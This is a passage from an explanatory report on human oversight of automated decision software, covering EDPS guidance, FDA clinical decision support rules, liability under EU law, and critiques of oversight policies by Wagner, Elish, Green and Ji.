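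The EDPS warns against using operators as a fallback for system failures, which can become an excuse to deploy poor software. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. An organisation that expects people to catch mistakes may also put less effort into testing its software.

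Operators should not be scapegoats after a failure either. The EDPS compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, bad procedures or a confusing cockpit. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why she had so many alerts and why the procedures did not help her. At the benefits agency, an investigator would ask who hid the file and who set the quota before asking why Officer A pressed Enter.

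### An American test based on independent review

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must allow for human review. In American medical device law, software can escape regulation as a device partly because a clinician can review its advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026:

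1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

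Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition and remains a device however well it explains its output. For other software, the fourth condition is in effect a design test. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the information it needs and describe in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the clinical guidelines and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A fraud tool built this way might have warned Officer A that the latest rent was ten times the previous one.

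Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the output independently. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

The FDA's guidance became more permissive on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the revision with the 2022 version. The FDA previously treated software that gave a single, specific answer as a device. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) overstates this change by saying that software giving a single recommendation can count as non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger note that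 the FDA could withdraw its leniency.

The FDA also dropped a statement that risk scores fail the third condition. It now gives examples of scores it does not intend to regulate, such as a general prediction of future heart problems, but a prediction for the next 24 hours would still fall under its oversight. Developers can now describe their methods in less detail. The FDA also moved the discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth. On 29 January, it replaced the revision with the current text, which keeps all these changes.

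Cooley's lawyers criticise the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article, Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decisions. Later experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but they do not support treating time pressure as the main danger. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment could work without the pressures of a ward, and many still followed an AI that had stopped working. The FDA's more doubtful assumption is therefore that clinicians with enough time and information will review the advice independently.

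The exemption gives developers a good reason to make their software easy to check. However, it depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians check the basis for its advice, not on whether they do. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. Software that qualifies also reaches hospitals without FDA review, so the clinician's own check matters more. If she accepts the advice without looking at its basis, the software is used with neither check.

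### Blame without control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automated in all but name, with a person added as a rubber stamp. The person's presence in the process then matters more to the law than her influence on it. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner argues that rules tend to regulate either human decisions or automated ones, so an organisation can avoid the rules on automation by adding a person who appears to have made the decision.

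Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) explains how blame reaches the operator. The operator takes the blame, as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, although the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation partly because the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

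The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is harder to classify. A self-driving Uber car hit the pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that American accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure that she kept watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control, since she could have put down the phone, but Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a car drive itself for hours, which makes distraction likely.

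Officer A's case is clearer, because the screen hides the evidence she needs. If the agency disciplines her but doesn't change the screen, the next officer will probably make the same mistake.

### How a screen could affect liability

Wagner and Elish criticise how societies assign blame, but a court cannot simply apply their arguments as law. The table separates existing EU rules from arguments a lawyer could build on them.

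| | Established rule | Possible argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The AI Act's oversight duties fall on organisations, not on her personally | She was not careless, because the screen hid what she needed |
| Deployer | It answers for its unlawful use of personal data, and Article 26 will require it to support reviewers | Its quota or its essay requirement made real review impossible |
| Provider | Article 14 will require a design that people can oversee, and product liability law covers certain harm from defective software | A screen that steers people into errors is itself a defect |

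The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these provider and deployer duties. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower amount. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so victims must rely mostly on general law. In many countries, employers have to compensate outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work, though the details vary. Doctors and other professionals may also face claims or disciplinary proceedings personally.

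The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) is more promising for some victims. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 will be such a requirement once it applies. The maker owes the injured person the full amount even if someone else's mistake contributed, so a patient harmed by both a defective screen and a careless doctor can still claim all of it from the maker.

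The directive would not help the claimant with the mistyped rent. It covers death, injury, property damage, and lost or corrupted data, but not purely financial losses such as stopped benefits. The claimant would have to appeal the decision or sue the agency under other rules.

Even with a good legal argument, the victim may have to show that a better screen would have prevented the error. Planted errors could help here. Let p be the share of wrong outputs that officers catch on the existing screen, and q the share they catch on a better one. If every error that they catch on the existing screen is one they would also catch on the better one, then the chance that the better screen would have caught an error they missed is

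(q − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose officers catch 20 per cent of wrong flags on Officer A's screen and 80 per cent on Officer B's. Of every 100 wrong flags, they miss 80 on A's screen and would have caught 60 of those on B's, so there is a 75 per cent chance that B's screen would have prevented a given miss. If B's screen catches only 40 per cent, the chance falls to 25 per cent. An English civil court asks whether something is more likely than not, so a 75 per cent chance could support a claim, but a 25 per cent chance could not do so alone. Courts in some other countries expect stronger proof.

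Who answers for an error may also depend on who designed which part of the screen. If the software company supplied the red banner and the agency added the essay requirement, each could blame the other. The provider's instructions and dated copies of the screen would then be important evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the two might share responsibility under data protection law, since the AI Act gives the provider duties that affect how reviewers work, but this is not an established rule.

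### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better duties of this kind would solve the main problem. He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public or its representatives to review that case before the agency adopts the algorithm.

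A study that the EDPS describes supports his doubts. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

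The Allegheny County screeners, who had training, time and access to the records, often resisted wrong scores, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee software well. How well they can do so therefore depends partly on conditions that a law could require.

This suggests, in reply to Green, that the law should require proof that oversight is effective, not merely that a reviewer is present. Suppose a regulator demanded that officers catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors and wrongly reject no more than 5 per cent of correct flags. A screen would pass if officers using it performed like Officer B, who catches 80 per cent and wrongly rejects about 2 per cent. It would fail if they performed like Officer C, with 6 per cent on both measures, and the agency could then no longer use its reviewers to justify the software.

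Nobody has shown that regulators can run such tests well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle requirements such as effective oversight. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules. A provider might test its screen on rested volunteers reviewing ten cases, when the agency's officers have 60 to review. The results could also become outdated whenever the software, screen or workload changed. A regulator would therefore need to test officers in their ordinary work and repeat the test after major changes.

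Testing can address only part of Green's objection. Officers might catch nearly every typing error in a fraud tool that flags poor families for investigation far more often than it should. The agency couldn't tell from their hit rate whether it ought to use the tool, and Green is right that somebody must decide that before anyone designs its interface.

### The person whose case it is

Most of these duties concern what the reviewer can see and do. In a May 2026 paper, Ji argues that research on oversight is similarly narrow, focusing on whether a judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement with AI support. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person subject to that judgement has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

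Officer A may never notice the mistyped rent, and even a well-designed screen can't supply the correct figure, because only the claimant knows it. If the agency sent the claimant the figures behind the flag before an officer saw it, a short reply might settle the case. The EDPS similarly recommends explanations that let people understand, review and challenge a decision.

Ji argues that appeals and corrections usually begin after an institution has decided what counts as a good outcome. They may therefore help somebody obtain a loan or a benefit without letting them question how the institution defined risk or need. The paper is philosophical and does not test any procedure. It is also mainly about decisions that shape a person's life, such as choosing a career, so its argument only partly applies to a disputed rent entry.

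Giving claimants a larger role could also become an excuse for poor review. An agency might send claimants the figures and treat silence as agreement, although some will not understand the letter and others will be too ill or frightened to answer. Cigna, for instance, expected few patients to appeal its denials. Ji points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and suffer more when something goes wrong. The claimants who most need an officer to notice a mistake may therefore be the least likely to report it.
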